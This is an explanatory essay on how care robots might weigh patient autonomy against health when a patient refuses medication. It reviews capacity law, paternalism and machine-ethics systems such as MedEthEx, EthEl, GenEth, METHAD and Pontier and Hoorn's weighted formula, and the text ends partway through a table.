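# Whether and how healthcare robots should weigh patient autonomy

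## Patient autonomy and the decisions a care robot faces

Care robots assist, monitor or keep company with patients or older people. Many remind people to take their medicine, and some people refuse. For example, a robot might bring a tablet to an eighty-year-old woman who lives at home and has high blood pressure, and she might say she does not want it. The robot could accept her answer and leave, ask again in half an hour, explain what the tablet is for, or message her nurse. A more forceful robot could keep the television off until she gives in, or block the doorway when she tries to leave the room.

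Each of these options affects both her health and her patient autonomy, meaning her authority and ability to decide about her own body, care and life. Accepting the refusal leaves the decision with her but may raise her risk of a stroke. Messaging the nurse may protect her health but shares something she might have preferred to keep private. Several research groups have built moral reasoners, programs that score or rank possible actions by ethical principles, so that a robot could choose among such options itself.

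Whether a robot should do so depends on three questions. The first is whether its program contains a good account of autonomy. The second is whether the robot can find out the facts that account requires, such as whether the woman understands what the tablet does. The third is whether a machine can have the authority to overrule her. That is far from obvious, so even a robot with a sound theory and good information might not be entitled to act on its conclusion.

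### The four principles and informed consent

Doctors and ethicists usually discuss such cases using four principles, which the philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out in the 1970s. They are respect for autonomy, beneficence (the duty to benefit the patient), non-maleficence (the duty to avoid harming the patient) and justice (the duty to share out care and its burdens fairly). The principles are not ranked, so a conflict between them calls for judgement. In the case of the tablet, beneficence conflicts with autonomy. Justice plays a smaller part, though each alert takes some of the nurse's time away from other patients.

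*Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 248 publications using these four principles and a fifth, explicability, which concerns whether people can understand how a system works and who is accountable for it. Many of the effects it lists have both benefits and drawbacks. A robot can reduce an older person's dependence on other people but leave them relying on a machine that may break down. It collects health data, which threatens privacy, but it may intrude less on the patient's private life than a human carer does.

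In everyday medicine, respect for autonomy mostly takes the form of informed consent. A clinician explains what a treatment involves, its risks and the alternatives, and the patient agrees or declines without pressure. Consent means little unless the patient is also entitled to refuse, even for reasons the clinician thinks poor. But a patient's consent or refusal has this authority only if the patient is able to make the decision.

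### When a refusal counts

That ability is decision-making capacity. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, presumes that a person has it. Nobody may treat her as unable to decide until all practicable steps to help her have failed, and an unwise decision alone does not prove that she is unable. She lacks capacity only if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves her unable to do at least one of four things: understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision by any means. The official *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* (2005) call this test "functional" because it focuses on how the person decides.

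The test applies to a particular decision at a particular time. A man with dementia may be unable to manage his savings but able to decide whether he wants lunch. Under section 3 of the Act, he only needs to retain the information for a short time, and he counts as understanding it if he can follow an explanation in simple language or with pictures. His age, appearance or diagnosis alone cannot determine whether he is able to decide.

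Suppose the woman says that the tablet makes her dizzy and that she would rather live with high blood pressure. She has understood and weighed the information, and her refusal stands. Suppose instead she says she took it an hour ago, but the dispenser's log shows that she did not. This may be an ordinary slip that the robot could easily correct, or a sign that she can no longer retain what she needs to know. A speech recogniser would register both answers as a "no". The law still allows the robot to help her decide, since a plain explanation, a picture of the tablet or a second visit at a better hour would all seem to be practicable steps.

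If she lacks capacity on this matter, somebody else may act in her best interests. The Act requires that person to consider her past and present wishes, and the beliefs and values that would probably have influenced her, and to consult those who care for her where practicable. A carer who takes reasonable steps to check her capacity, and who reasonably believes both that she lacks it and that the act is in her best interests, is protected from liability as if she had consented. To restrain her, the carer must also reasonably believe that restraint is necessary to prevent harm to her, and the restraint must be proportionate to the likelihood and seriousness of that harm. Restraint includes any restriction of her freedom of movement, whether or not she resists, so the robot in the doorway would probably be restraining her.

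All of these provisions depend on what a person reasonably believes. A robot is not a person in law, and its estimate that the woman lacks capacity is at most evidence that a carer might rely on. On its face, the Act therefore does not readily cover a robot that decides by itself to override a patient, that is, to act against the patient's expressed refusal or wish.

### Paternalism, soft and hard

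Overriding someone for their own good is paternalism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, a carer acts paternalistically if the carer interferes with a patient's liberty or autonomy without the patient's consent, and only because the carer believes it will be good for the patient. A robot that nags a patient to take medication because its operator has a target for doses taken would fall outside this definition, and its nagging would be harder to defend than paternalism.

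The usual example comes from John Stuart Mill. A man is about to walk across a damaged bridge, and nobody can warn him because he does not speak the language. A soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the danger, and let him go if he does. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him even if he does. Arneson (1998) writes in *Paternalism* that the soft view allows interference only with a choice that was not "substantially voluntary". This can include a choice made by someone who is able to decide but is acting on a mistake. If the woman believes that the tablet is an antibiotic she finished last week, a soft paternalist would have the robot correct her and then accept her answer.

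Reminders are a mild case. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein counts them among "nudges", which influence a choice without removing any option. A single reminder at eight o'clock fits that description, but the tenth in an hour fits it poorly, because the patient may by then be complying because the reminders have worn her down. None of the definitions specifies how many reminders amount to pressure, but someone has to set that number in the software.

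The philosophical dispute also affects whether a program can weigh autonomy at all. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, can count autonomy as one good among others, and can restrict it today if the patient will have more of it later. Many Kantians hold that an adult's rational choice limits what others may do for her benefit, however large the benefit. A program that adds a score for autonomy to a score for health therefore follows the consequentialist approach, whatever numbers it contains.

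Another objection is that all of this treats the patient as someone who decides alone and should be left to do so. On the view called relational autonomy, people form and exercise their autonomy through their relationships, so support from a spouse or a nurse can be part of deciding for oneself. A robot could then damage a patient's autonomy without overriding her, for example by replacing the visits in which she used to talk things over.

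### What care robots do at the end of 2026

Care robots' tasks have changed less than the robots themselves. In *Robotics in Elderly Healthcare*, Khaksar, Saplacan and colleagues (2023) reviewed 20 research projects that ran between 2008 and 2021. The robots in these projects already offered reminders, fall detection, health monitoring and support with movement. The review included only robots that the user could control entirely and that had safety features such as an emergency stop. Ethics received limited attention in the projects.

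*The elderly and injured are using robots as home care support* (O'Brien, 2026) describes a visit to Brenda and Brian Marquis, who live with a reminder robot in a pilot run by a University of New Hampshire laboratory. Brian, who is 59, has dementia and a brain injury from a car crash. The wheeled robot, which the couple call Robbie, is a Stretch 4, a model its maker sells for nearly $30,000. It comes out of the hallway several times a day, and before exercise it asks Brian whether he wants to start and tells him to answer yes or no. Its care protocol, which hangs on the couple's wall, also covers meals, medicine and an evening routine. The robot prompts him to wash only after he has entered the bathroom.

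Brian says the robot "kind of set me free", because he cannot remember to wash without it. This fairly illustrates the relational view, since he depends on the prompts and has more control over his day because of them. The arrangement also has drawbacks that a designer would need to consider. The robot uses its own cameras and other sensors in the home to determine where it is and who is in the room. And because his wife now feels able to go out for groceries while the robot stays with him, a refusal may well come when no one else is in the apartment.

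*Two-Way Care with Hyodol, a Seven-Year-Old Grandchild* (Gu, 2026) reported that 185 local governments in South Korea use Hyodol, a soft toy in the shape of a small child that gives medication reminders and holds simple conversations. Some owners become very attached to such dolls. A 78-year-old woman in Geo News' *In ageing South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly* (2026) lives alone with one that greets her and sings to her, and she says she prefers it to people. Companionship can therefore put pressure on a patient, because a reminder is harder to turn down from something one loves than from an alarm clock.

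Robots are less advanced at physical care. The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026) reports that researchers at Cornell University have placed a feeding robot in a home for a month. In November 2026 the humanoid robot AIREC lifted a 15-kilogram medical mannequin from a hospital bed, carried it to a wheelchair and set it down without a caregiver. *Into My Arms* (2026), the paper on this work, presents it as the first such transfer by a humanoid. The Chinese news site Ifeng reported in *Care Robot Lifts "Old Person" into Wheelchair Unaided for the First Time* (2026) that AIREC's shoulders are too weak for people above roughly 50 kilograms.

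The most common robots in hospitals fetch and carry. HCA Florida JFK Hospital, for example, uses them to move specimens, medications and equipment, according to PYMNTS's *Robots Give Hospitals More Capacity Without Adding Beds* (2026). Taking blood samples to a laboratory hardly affects anyone's autonomy, but tasks close to the body and inside the home do, and these are also the tasks people ask for. In a small Kyung Hee University survey of 104 people aged 65 and over, reported by The Korea Daily, the most common request was for safety checks during bathing and toilet use (32.7%), while 31.7% worried about robots touching their bodies.

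AIREC also shows that a robot's autonomy is different from a patient's. Engineers call a robot autonomous when it acts without supervision, and by that measure the transfer was a success. But the robot replayed its movements "open-loop", meaning that it did not adjust them to what it sensed, although it would halt if its balance left a safe range. The transfer used a mannequin, whereas a patient could change their mind halfway to the wheelchair. We therefore can't infer how much autonomy a patient has from how much the robot has. Robbie follows a fixed protocol and seems to have given Brian Marquis more say over his day, while a far more independent robot could leave its patient with less.

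### Three ways to design for a refusal

Designers have broadly three ways of preparing a robot for the woman who declines her tablet. The first is to fix in advance what it may do. Such a robot might remind her twice, explain once if she asks, and never block a door or withhold anything. Its behaviour is easy to predict and inspect, and it needs to know little about her. People make the ethical decision when they write the rules, perhaps considering what patients and the public would accept. But they cannot foresee every situation, and two reminders may be too few for a drug she must not miss and too many for a vitamin pill. In van Rysewyk and Pontier's collection *Machine Medical Ethics* (2015), Tatjana Kochetkova takes a cautious position of this kind and would limit machines to cases that professional codes of conduct already cover.

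Alternatively, the robot can predict how each option would affect the patient and weigh the effects against one another. This design most needs a theory of autonomy. One Dutch model divides autonomy into six parts, including privacy and the ability to reflect. A robot that weighs effects can treat the vitamin and the vital drug differently, whereas fixed rules do so only if somebody anticipated the difference. But it needs estimates of how much harm a missed dose would do, how much a second reminder would bother the patient, and whether she understands what she is refusing. An error in any of these estimates directly affects the choice. Agreement with experts on a few cases is also weak evidence that the theory is right, because different theories can reach the same verdict. In the same collection, Gary Comstock and Joshua Lucas show that a utilitarian procedure agrees with Susan Leigh Anderson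 and Michael Anderson's duty-based method on the medical case the Andersons had examined.

The last option is for the robot to pass the decision to a person. Mark Waser, another contributor to van Rysewyk and Pontier, wants medical machines to recognise when a situation is beyond them and needs a human specialist. This deals most directly with the problem of authority, because a nurse or a relative can form a reasonable belief about the woman's capacity and be held responsible for it. But the robot still needs a rule for when to call, and calling against her wishes already takes away some of her privacy. If the nurse does not answer, the robot still faces the decision about the tablet, so its designers must have settled in advance what it does then.

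## A robot that reminds patients to take their medicine, and rules learned from ethicists

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, have worked on programs that reason about moral questions since the early 2000s. They wanted a program that could weigh a patient's autonomy against her health without a programmer first deciding how much each should count. They collected cases on which ethicists agree and had a computer find a rule that fits the verdicts. They used this method first in an adviser for doctors and later in a robot that reminds people to take their medicine.

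They began with plain utilitarianism. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes a program called Jeremy. The user estimates how much pleasure or displeasure each action would bring to each person (from −2 to +2) and how likely that effect is (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). Jeremy multiplies the two figures, adds up the products for each action and recommends the action with the highest total. The arithmetic was simple, but most ethicists reject the theory behind it because it can allow killing one person to save five.

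The Andersons turned instead to W. D. Ross, a British philosopher who held in 1930 that people have several "prima facie" duties, each binding unless a stronger one outweighs it in a given case. Ross offered no procedure for deciding which duty is stronger and left that to intuition. MedEthEx, the Andersons' medical adviser program, supplies a procedure for one kind of conflict between duties.

### How MedEthEx learned its rule

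When a competent adult refuses a treatment that a doctor recommends, the doctor can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The doctor cannot force the treatment on the patient.

For each of the two actions, MedEthEx needs three whole numbers, for non-maleficence, beneficence and respect for autonomy. The scale runs from −2 (a serious violation of the duty) to +2 (the greatest satisfaction of it). An action scores −2 on non-maleficence if it will probably lead to severe harm that the doctor could have prevented, and +2 if it will probably prevent such harm. Beneficence works in the same way for the patient's quality of life. On autonomy, trying again always scores −1, while accepting the refusal scores +2 if the doctor believes the refusal is fully autonomous and +1 if not.

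A refusal is fully autonomous if the patient understands the situation and the likely consequences, and is free of both outside constraints, such as pressure from relatives or lack of money, and inner ones, such as pain, irrational fear or values that will probably change. Judging whether a refusal meets these conditions is the hardest part of the problem, and the doctor has to do it before the rule can be applied. MedEthEx provides questions to help, but it can't check the answers.

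Three levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy make 18 possible cases, and the researchers gave the program four of them. In the table, each set of three numbers lists non-maleficence, beneficence and autonomy in that order, and the last column shows the better action's scores minus the worse action's.

| Patient's refusal | Try again | Accept | Verdict | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
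| Refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-held religious beliefs | +2, +2, −1 | −2, −2, +2 | Accept | −4, −4, +3 |
| Refuses a drug that would ease the symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours that it is unsafe | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | Accept | 0, −2, +2 |
| Refuses chemotherapy that would add a few months of life, having convinced himself he has no cancer | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | Try again | +2, +2, −2 |
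| Refuses safe surgery on a large facial growth, apparently out of depression | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | Try again | 0, +4, −2 |

Swapping the two actions in each case gave four negative examples. The researchers then used inductive logic programming, a method that finds logical rules to fit examples. It looked for the least specific rule that covered all four positive cases and none of the negative ones. By the rule it found, one action is preferable to another if the differences between their scores satisfy at least one of four clauses:

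1. autonomy is at least +3;
2. non-maleficence is at least −1, beneficence at least −3 and autonomy at least −1;
3. non-maleficence is at least +1 and autonomy at least −2;
4. beneficence is at least +3 and autonomy at least −2.

Anderson and colleagues say that the doctor should challenge a refusal only if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would violate non-maleficence to any degree or severely violate beneficence. This is a very mild form of soft paternalism. When a refusal is fully autonomous, trying again has an autonomy difference of −3, which is too low to satisfy any clause of the rule, so no amount of harm can justify even a second attempt at persuasion.

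The researchers remark that simple weights cannot express how the duties relate, and two of their own cases prove it. If the weights on non-maleficence, beneficence and autonomy are *n*, *b* and *a*, then accepting the religious refusal requires 3*a* > 4(*n* + *b*), and challenging the cancer patient requires *n* + *b* > *a*. Together these give 3*a* > 4*a*, which is impossible if autonomy has any positive weight. The rule reaches both verdicts, but a program with one fixed weight per duty could not do so from these scores.

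The rule also gave what the researchers considered the right answer in the other 14 cases. This is less impressive than it sounds because they had chosen the four training cases well. The religious refusal combines the greatest harm with the greatest loss of benefit, so if the doctor should accept it, the doctor should accept every other fully autonomous refusal. The verdicts came from a 1989 book by the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the project's own ethicist, whose views the researchers took to reflect a general consensus.

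One of those verdicts is doubtful. The man with the virus has heard false rumours, and MedEthEx's verdict is that the doctor should accept his refusal because the drug would do him little good. But the doctor could tell him that the rumours are false. MedEthEx scores any second attempt to change his mind as −1 on autonomy, whether the doctor nags him or gives him the facts he lacks, because the scoring covers freedom from interference but not improvements in the patient's ability to choose. An explanation should probably count in favour of his autonomy, since information is part of making a considered choice.

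### From adviser to reminder robot

MedEthEx gives advice that a doctor can ignore, but the Andersons' next system, EthEl (short for ethical elder care robot), acts on its own conclusions. By 2010, when they described EthEl in *Robot Be Good* in Scientific American, they had programmed its rule into Nao, a small humanoid robot made by the French company Aldebaran Robotics. Nao could find a patient, bring her the medicine, talk to her and email an overseer. As far as the Andersons knew, it was the first robot to use an ethical principle to choose its actions.

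The overseer, usually a doctor, enters five things for each medicine: when the patient should take it, the most harm that could follow if she doesn't, how long that harm would take to develop, the most good the medicine could do, and how long that good would take to disappear. The robot uses these to calculate how far each action satisfies or violates the three duties, and it recalculates as time passes. It reminds the patient when reminding her becomes preferable to not doing so. If she refuses, it leaves her alone until she could come to harm or lose considerable benefit, and then it notifies the overseer. Reminding her too often or notifying the overseer too soon would violate her autonomy.

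Suppose that missing a tablet could cause level 2 harm after four hours, and that the harm builds up evenly. After two hours it would reach level 1, and on a simple reading of the rule, the robot would then email the nurse if the patient was still refusing. If the tablet is a vitamin pill that brings at most a small benefit, neither threshold is ever reached, so the robot never reports the patient. How persistent the robot is about each drug therefore depends on the doctor's estimates.

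In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (2018), J. N. Hooker and Tae Wan Kim of Carnegie Mellon University assigned numbers to one of the Andersons' cases, in which a patient declines a medicine that would make her slightly more comfortable. Notifying the overseer scores 0 for non-maleficence, +1 for beneficence and −2 for autonomy, while not notifying scores 0, −1 and +2. Subtracting the first set of scores from the second gives 0, −2 and +4. These differences satisfy the first MedEthEx clause, so the robot should not notify the overseer, which is also the ethicists' verdict.

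But with these autonomy scores, the MedEthEx clauses would stop the robot from notifying anyone about any drug, however vital, because a difference of −4 is too low to satisfy any of them. The rule for Nao therefore has to be different. As Scientific American gives it, a healthcare robot should challenge a patient's decision whenever doing otherwise would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote her welfare. The rule no longer requires her refusal to be less than fully autonomous. The Andersons assume that the patient is a competent adult, and the overseer enters nothing about her reasons for refusing.

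This changes the result for the woman with high blood pressure who says her tablet makes her dizzy and she would rather accept the risk. MedEthEx would have a doctor respect her refusal. Nao would email her overseer once the expected harm was large enough, just as it would if she had forgotten what the tablet was for. In effect, the robot has moved from soft towards hard paternalism. This can be defended because a message to a nurse is a small interference, and a nurse can find out what the robot cannot. But the defence works only if the nurse's visit settles the matter. If the robot reports the woman again the day after she gives her reasons, it is pressuring her over a choice she is entitled to make.

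### Seven duties and a table of actions

The reminder robot had few options. The Andersons also imagined a full day for EthEl, in which the robot charges its battery, fetches a nurse for a distressed resident and gives out medicine at ten o'clock. A robot that does all this needs more duties and a more complicated rule.

*Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (Anderson and Anderson, 2015) describes GenEth, a program that develops the scoring system with an ethicist. It starts from a rule that treats all actions as equally good. The ethicist enters cases, names the features that matter in each and gives the right action. If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, GenEth flags a contradiction, and the ethicist has to add a feature that separates them or allow finer degrees of an existing one. For example, an ethicist might want a robot to report one patient's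 refusal but not another's, although both cases score the same on harm, benefit and autonomy. If only the first patient had agreed to such reports, prior agreement would become a new feature with its own duty.

This makes disagreements visible and lets an engineer trace each clause of the finished rule to the cases behind it. A robot could justify a reminder by pointing to a similar case that ethicists had settled. The Andersons don't want machines to decide where ethicists disagree, but they expect agreement to be common because they think people agree more readily on how machines should treat them than on how to treat one another.

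A rule learned from a few cases can still go wrong outside them. In the paper's example, a car may take control from its driver, and GenEth derived a five-clause rule for it from six cases. Under one clause, an action is preferable if it does better at staying in lane. Under another, an action is preferable if it does better at preventing imminent harm to people. If the only way to avoid a pedestrian is to leave the lane, staying and leaving are each preferable to the other. The Andersons expect further cases to refine the rule, and a single case would fix this fault. Somebody has to think of that case, though, which is also a weakness of rules written by hand.

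With Vincent Berenz of the Max Planck Institute, the Andersons then built a "value-driven" eldercare robot. *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017) lists ten things the robot can perceive, including a low battery, the time for a reminder, a refusal of medication and a patient who has not moved for a long time. The robot uses these to fill in a table that scores six actions on seven duties, then applies the learned rule to pick the best action. In the paper's worked example, every action scores 0 on three of the duties: avoiding harm, avoiding non-interaction and preventing immobility. The scores on the other four are as follows.

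| Duty | Charge | Remind | Engage | Warn | Notify | Seek task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honour commitments | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Stay ready | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Do good | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Respect autonomy | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 0 |

The robot chooses to remind the patient. Reminding and charging differ only in the first two rows, so the rule must rank keeping a commitment above keeping the battery full, at least at these levels. The six actions do not include leaving the patient alone, so the robot does that by choosing another action, such as charging or looking for another task.

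In this example, a reminder doesn't lower the patient's autonomy score, a warning lowers it by 1 and notifying a person lowers it by 2. That ordering seems sensible, and it fits the idea that a single reminder is only a nudge. But every notification gets the same number, whether it goes to a nurse who already knows the patient's views or to a daughter she wanted to keep them from. The seven duties also don't cover whether the patient understands what she is refusing, so, as in MedEthEx, someone must judge that separately or leave it out.

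Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) report implementing the system in simulation and on a real robot. No trial with patients seems to have followed, so there is no evidence on how older people would react to its reminders and reports, or on how often it would mistake a long nap for the immobility it is supposed to prevent.

### The case against learning from intuition

Hooker and Kim admire the Andersons' work but reject its foundation. They argue that ethicists' verdicts on cases are intuitions, and that irrelevant details can sway people's moral intuitions. They add that professional ethicists do no better than anyone else. They cite a research review for this but acknowledge in a footnote that it looked at whether ethicists act on their beliefs. That makes it only indirect evidence about verdicts on cases. They also find it odd to build machines to avoid human error and then train them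 on human judgement.

Another of their points is harder to answer, which is that a robot may face cases on which ethicists disagree, even though the Andersons would keep machines out of them. If the robot makes no decision about the woman's tablet, the effect is to leave the tablet in the dispenser. In an interview published as Anderson, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Moral Machines*, Michael Anderson suggested that when competing duties are very closely matched, a machine could choose either once time runs out. That may be good enough for a tie between duties, but it would not satisfy people who disagree about whether a patient's refusal should be final.

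The best reply to the objection about intuition is that the Andersons' method leaves the verdicts open to correction. Anyone can read the four training cases, dispute the one about the rumours, change it and see how that affects the rule. The Andersons took this procedure from the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed adjusting principles and judgements about cases until they fit each other. A theory that used no intuitions would still need some check that its results were acceptable, and people would presumably do that by looking at cases.

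Hooker and Kim also object that the Andersons' scoring would make the value of a person's autonomy depend on how many people stood to gain from violating it. They imagine a company that gets a manager sent to prison by testifying falsely against her, because this will please the media and raise the share price for 10,000 shareholders. If each shareholder's gain counts as 1, they say, the Andersons would have to score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001 to prevent this, whereas −2 would be enough with only one shareholder.

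This would be a strong objection to a program that adds up scores, but MedEthEx does not. Its first clause protects a fully autonomous refusal whatever the scores for harm and benefit, so more beneficiaries would make no difference. The objection does expose a gap in the training, because every case concerned a single patient whose choice mainly affected herself. Ethicists would have to give verdicts on cases where the choice also affects other people before the program could learn how to treat them. An obvious first case would be a patient who refuses treatment for an infectious disease.

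### Autonomy as freedom to carry out a plan

Hooker and Kim propose replacing learned rules with a version of Kant's ethics that programmers can write in formal logic. They start from the idea that people act for reasons, so every action follows a plan of the form "if these conditions hold, do this". A plan must pass three tests. First, it must be rational for the agent to believe that its reasons would still hold if everyone with the same reasons did the same thing. A plan to lie whenever it is convenient fails this test, because nobody would believe the lies if everybody followed it. Second, the plan must not interfere with other people's plans. Third, among the plans that pass the first two tests, the agent must choose one that it can rationally expect to do at least as much good as any other.

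The second test is their account of autonomy. Suppose you plan to cross a street if no car is coming. Pulling you back from an empty road interferes with your plan, but pulling you out of the path of a car you haven't noticed does not, because you never planned to cross in front of one. On this account, two plans conflict only if the conditions for both can hold at the same time. The example is close to Mill's bridge, and the rule puts the condition for soft paternalism into a form that a computer could check.

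For the comfort medicine, Hooker and Kim reach the opposite result from the Andersons. The patient may prefer that nobody tells the overseer, but they say a preference is not a plan. Notification doesn't stop her from doing anything she had planned to do, so it does not violate her autonomy. They also assume notifying does more good than keeping quiet, so by their third test the robot apparently ought to notify.

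They then change the case so that the patient loses some privileges if the robot reports her. The robot may notify only if she has given informed consent to that arrangement and had realistic alternatives to agreeing. The robot's plan is "if she has consented and has not taken the medicine, notify". A patient who knows this can plan to use her privileges if she has taken the medicine, or if she has neither taken it nor consented. Each of these plans has a condition that contradicts one of the robot's conditions, so her plans can never conflict with the robot's.

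The proposal about consent is the most useful part of the paper. When the robot arrives, a care home could ask each resident what the robot may report and to whom, and write the answer into a care protocol like the one on Brian and Brenda Marquis's wall. The robot would then not need a general theory of how bad a notification is.

The definition of autonomy is less convincing. If only interference with plans counts, telling a woman's daughter about her mother's refusal does not violate the mother's autonomy, although it is her medical information and her privacy is part of her negative autonomy. One could answer that she planned to keep the matter between herself and her doctor. But then the verdict depends on how somebody describes her plan, and Hooker and Kim leave that description to people and do not define "interfere." People therefore still rely on intuition, but at an earlier stage,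 where it may be harder to notice.

Hooker and Kim hold that stopping behaviour with no coherent rationale does not violate autonomy, although it may be wrong for other reasons. They include behaviour for which a person has not formed a clear rationale. This view is also a danger for the patients whom care robots are most likely to meet. A man with dementia who pushes the tablet away and cannot explain why would lose the protection of autonomy when he needs it. By contrast, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* presumes that a person has capacity unless it is established that they lack it.

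### METHAD, an adviser for hospital ethics cases

MedEthEx handles a single dilemma, but hospital ethics committees face many others. In *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (2022), Meier, Hein and colleagues built an adviser called METHAD to cover a much wider range, including consent in minors, advance directives and requests for futile treatment. They avoided logical rules like the Andersons' because such rules handle unclear data badly and would become very long and convoluted if they had to cover varied cases. They also avoided deep neural networks, which need huge numbers of examples and are hard to interpret.

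METHAD uses a fuzzy cognitive map, a network in which each node stands for something a person can name. The map has 21 nodes and 54 connections, each with a positive or negative weight. Some nodes hold facts about the case, some represent beneficence, non-maleficence and autonomy, and one gives the recommendation. At each step, a node multiplies every incoming value by the weight of its connection, adds up the results and uses an S-shaped curve to convert the total to a number between 0 and 1.

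Suppose, using invented weights, that full decision-making capacity (value 1) feeds into the autonomy node with a weight of 2, and adulthood (also 1) with a weight of 1. The total is 3, which a standard S-curve converts to about 0.95. If the patient lacks capacity, the total drops to 1 and the node's value to about 0.73. The node passes its new value along its connections, and the process repeats until the values stop changing. The final output ranges from 0 (strongly against the treatment) to 1 (strongly in favour).

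The patient and staff can fill in the 20 inputs together. For autonomy, they rate the patient's decision-making capacity at one of four levels, from "not capable" to "fully capable", and enter whether she is an adult. The middle levels are experimental, since clinicians usually judge that a patient either has capacity or doesn't, but they let METHAD give some weight to the wishes of a patient who lacks full capacity but can express preferences. If her capacity is impaired, they also enter how well any advance directive fits the present decision and how well informed her surrogate is about her wishes. When nobody knows what she would want, only the benefit and harm inputs should count. Meier and colleagues left out justice because countries disagree about how to share medical resources.

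The researchers derived the weights from 69 cases in medical ethics textbooks. Each case had a verdict, either from the book or from the team's own ethicists, who estimated what an ethics committee would most likely decide. A genetic algorithm began with random sets of weights, kept those whose results came closest to the verdicts, combined them, made occasional random changes and repeated these steps. The researchers also added copies of cases with a single input changed, so that the algorithm could learn which facts mattered.

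They then trained the system on two thirds of the cases and tested it on the rest, using three splits and ten models for each. METHAD agreed with the ethicists in 92% of the training cases and 75% of the test cases. An output above 0.5 counted as a recommendation to treat, so 0.55 counted as agreement even where the ethicists were certain that the patient should be treated. Agreement in the test cases was 92% for refusals of treatment, 60% for futile treatment and 27% for mental health, although there were only three mental health cases. An error rate of one in four on new cases is promising for a proof of concept but much too high for a system that acts by itself.

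METHAD's most revealing mistake was with competent patients who refuse highly beneficial treatment, such as Jehovah's Witnesses who decline blood transfusions. Its outputs were at first 0.3 to 0.6 too high, meaning it favoured treating these patients against their will much more than the ethicists did. Most training cases with large benefits and few side effects had ended in treatment, and the algorithm had difficulty learning that a refusal can override those factors. The researchers reduced the problem by adding more variations in which autonomy decides the outcome.

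Hooker and Kim's worry about outweighing autonomy did not apply to MedEthEx, but it applies here. A network that combines weighted values can learn to weight autonomy heavily, but its structure does not guarantee that a competent refusal will prevail when the expected benefit is greater than in any case it was trained on. Designers who want that guarantee would do better to check for a competent refusal first and use the network only when there is none.

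Meier and colleagues also acknowledge that committee decisions are not objectively right, and that training on them teaches a program to imitate committees. The map is easier to inspect than a neural network but more opaque than a good discussion among ethicists. They intend METHAD to support people's judgement, perhaps in teaching or in giving informal guidance to families, and foresee no unsupervised use for now.

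### What has followed since

Later designs for care robots mostly combine principles with learning. *Implementing ProSocial Rule Bending in Eldercare Robot Environment* gives the usual reasons: principles set in advance can guarantee ethical behaviour only in small, closed systems whose possible states the designers know, and learning alone needs large amounts of reliable data and a detailed model of the world. The Andersons' method already mixes the two to some extent, since it learns from cases how duties relate and then fixes the result before the robot starts work.

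Bioethics Today's *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots* recommends the Agent-Deed-Consequence model, which judges a situation by the character of the person acting, the act itself and its likely results. Its example is a robot that normally obeys the people in the house but has to tell an intruder from a neighbour who heard somebody fall. The Andersons' tables don't include character or intentions, which a robot would have to infer from what it sees and hears.

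Robotics has moved towards language models, which learn from vast amounts of text instead of a few dozen chosen cases. In the 2021 interview, Michael Anderson doubted that anyone could guarantee ethical behaviour from deep learning systems, because they are black boxes trained on unvetted data. Language models can handle far more of what a patient might say than Nao could, including her reasons for refusing a tablet, but an engineer cannot trace their answers to four cases in a table, as one could with Nao's.

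## A patient refuses an antibiotic: ethical principles as fixed weights

The Andersons thought that one fixed weight per duty could not express how the duties relate, but Pontier and Hoorn (2012) used fixed weights in *Toward machines that behave ethically better than humans do*. Their moral reasoner scores each action by adding up its weighted effects on three principles. They tested it on six cases of patients refusing treatment from the Buchanan and Brock book that the Andersons had also used. It matched the book's verdict in all six, but only after they added a rule to protect fully autonomous refusals.

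### The formula and the six cases

The program treats autonomy, non-maleficence and beneficence as goals, each with a weight. For every action, it also needs a belief about how far the action serves each goal, from −1 (works fully against it) to +1 (fully serves it). It multiplies each belief by the weight of the goal, adds up the three results and picks the action with the highest total:

morality of an action = (effect on autonomy × 1) + (effect on non-maleficence × 0.74) + (effect on beneficence × 0.52)

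Pontier and Hoorn based the order of the weights on the rule MedEthEx had learned, which they describe as the consensus in medical ethics. Autonomy comes first because that rule protects every fully autonomous refusal. Non-maleficence ranks above beneficence because even a slight violation of non-maleficence can justify a challenge. They do not explain the exact figures.

In each of the first two cases, a man refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly cure his infection, which will probably kill him if untreated. One man has an irrational fear of medicines, perhaps because a relative died soon after taking one. The other has long-standing religious beliefs that forbid medication. The verdict is that the health worker should try again to persuade the frightened man but accept the religious man's refusal.

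For the frightened man, trying again fully serves non-maleficence and beneficence and works partly against autonomy, so it scores 0.74 + 0.52 − 0.5 = 0.76. Accepting his refusal scores −0.74 − 0.52 + 0.5 = −0.76, so the program recommends trying again.

For the religious man, trying again still scores 0.76. Accepting his refusal fully respects his autonomy, so its autonomy value is 1 instead of 0.5, and its total is −0.74 − 0.52 + 1 = −0.26. By the formula alone, the health worker should press him too. Pontier and Hoorn therefore added a rule that gives 2 extra points to any action believed to respect autonomy fully. This raises the score for accepting his refusal to 1.74, above the 0.76 for trying again.

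The table shows the scores that the published weights and the extra rule give for all six cases. Each set of three values lists non-maleficence, beneficence and autonomy, in that order.

| Patient's refusal | Try again | Accept | Score, try again | Score, accept | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
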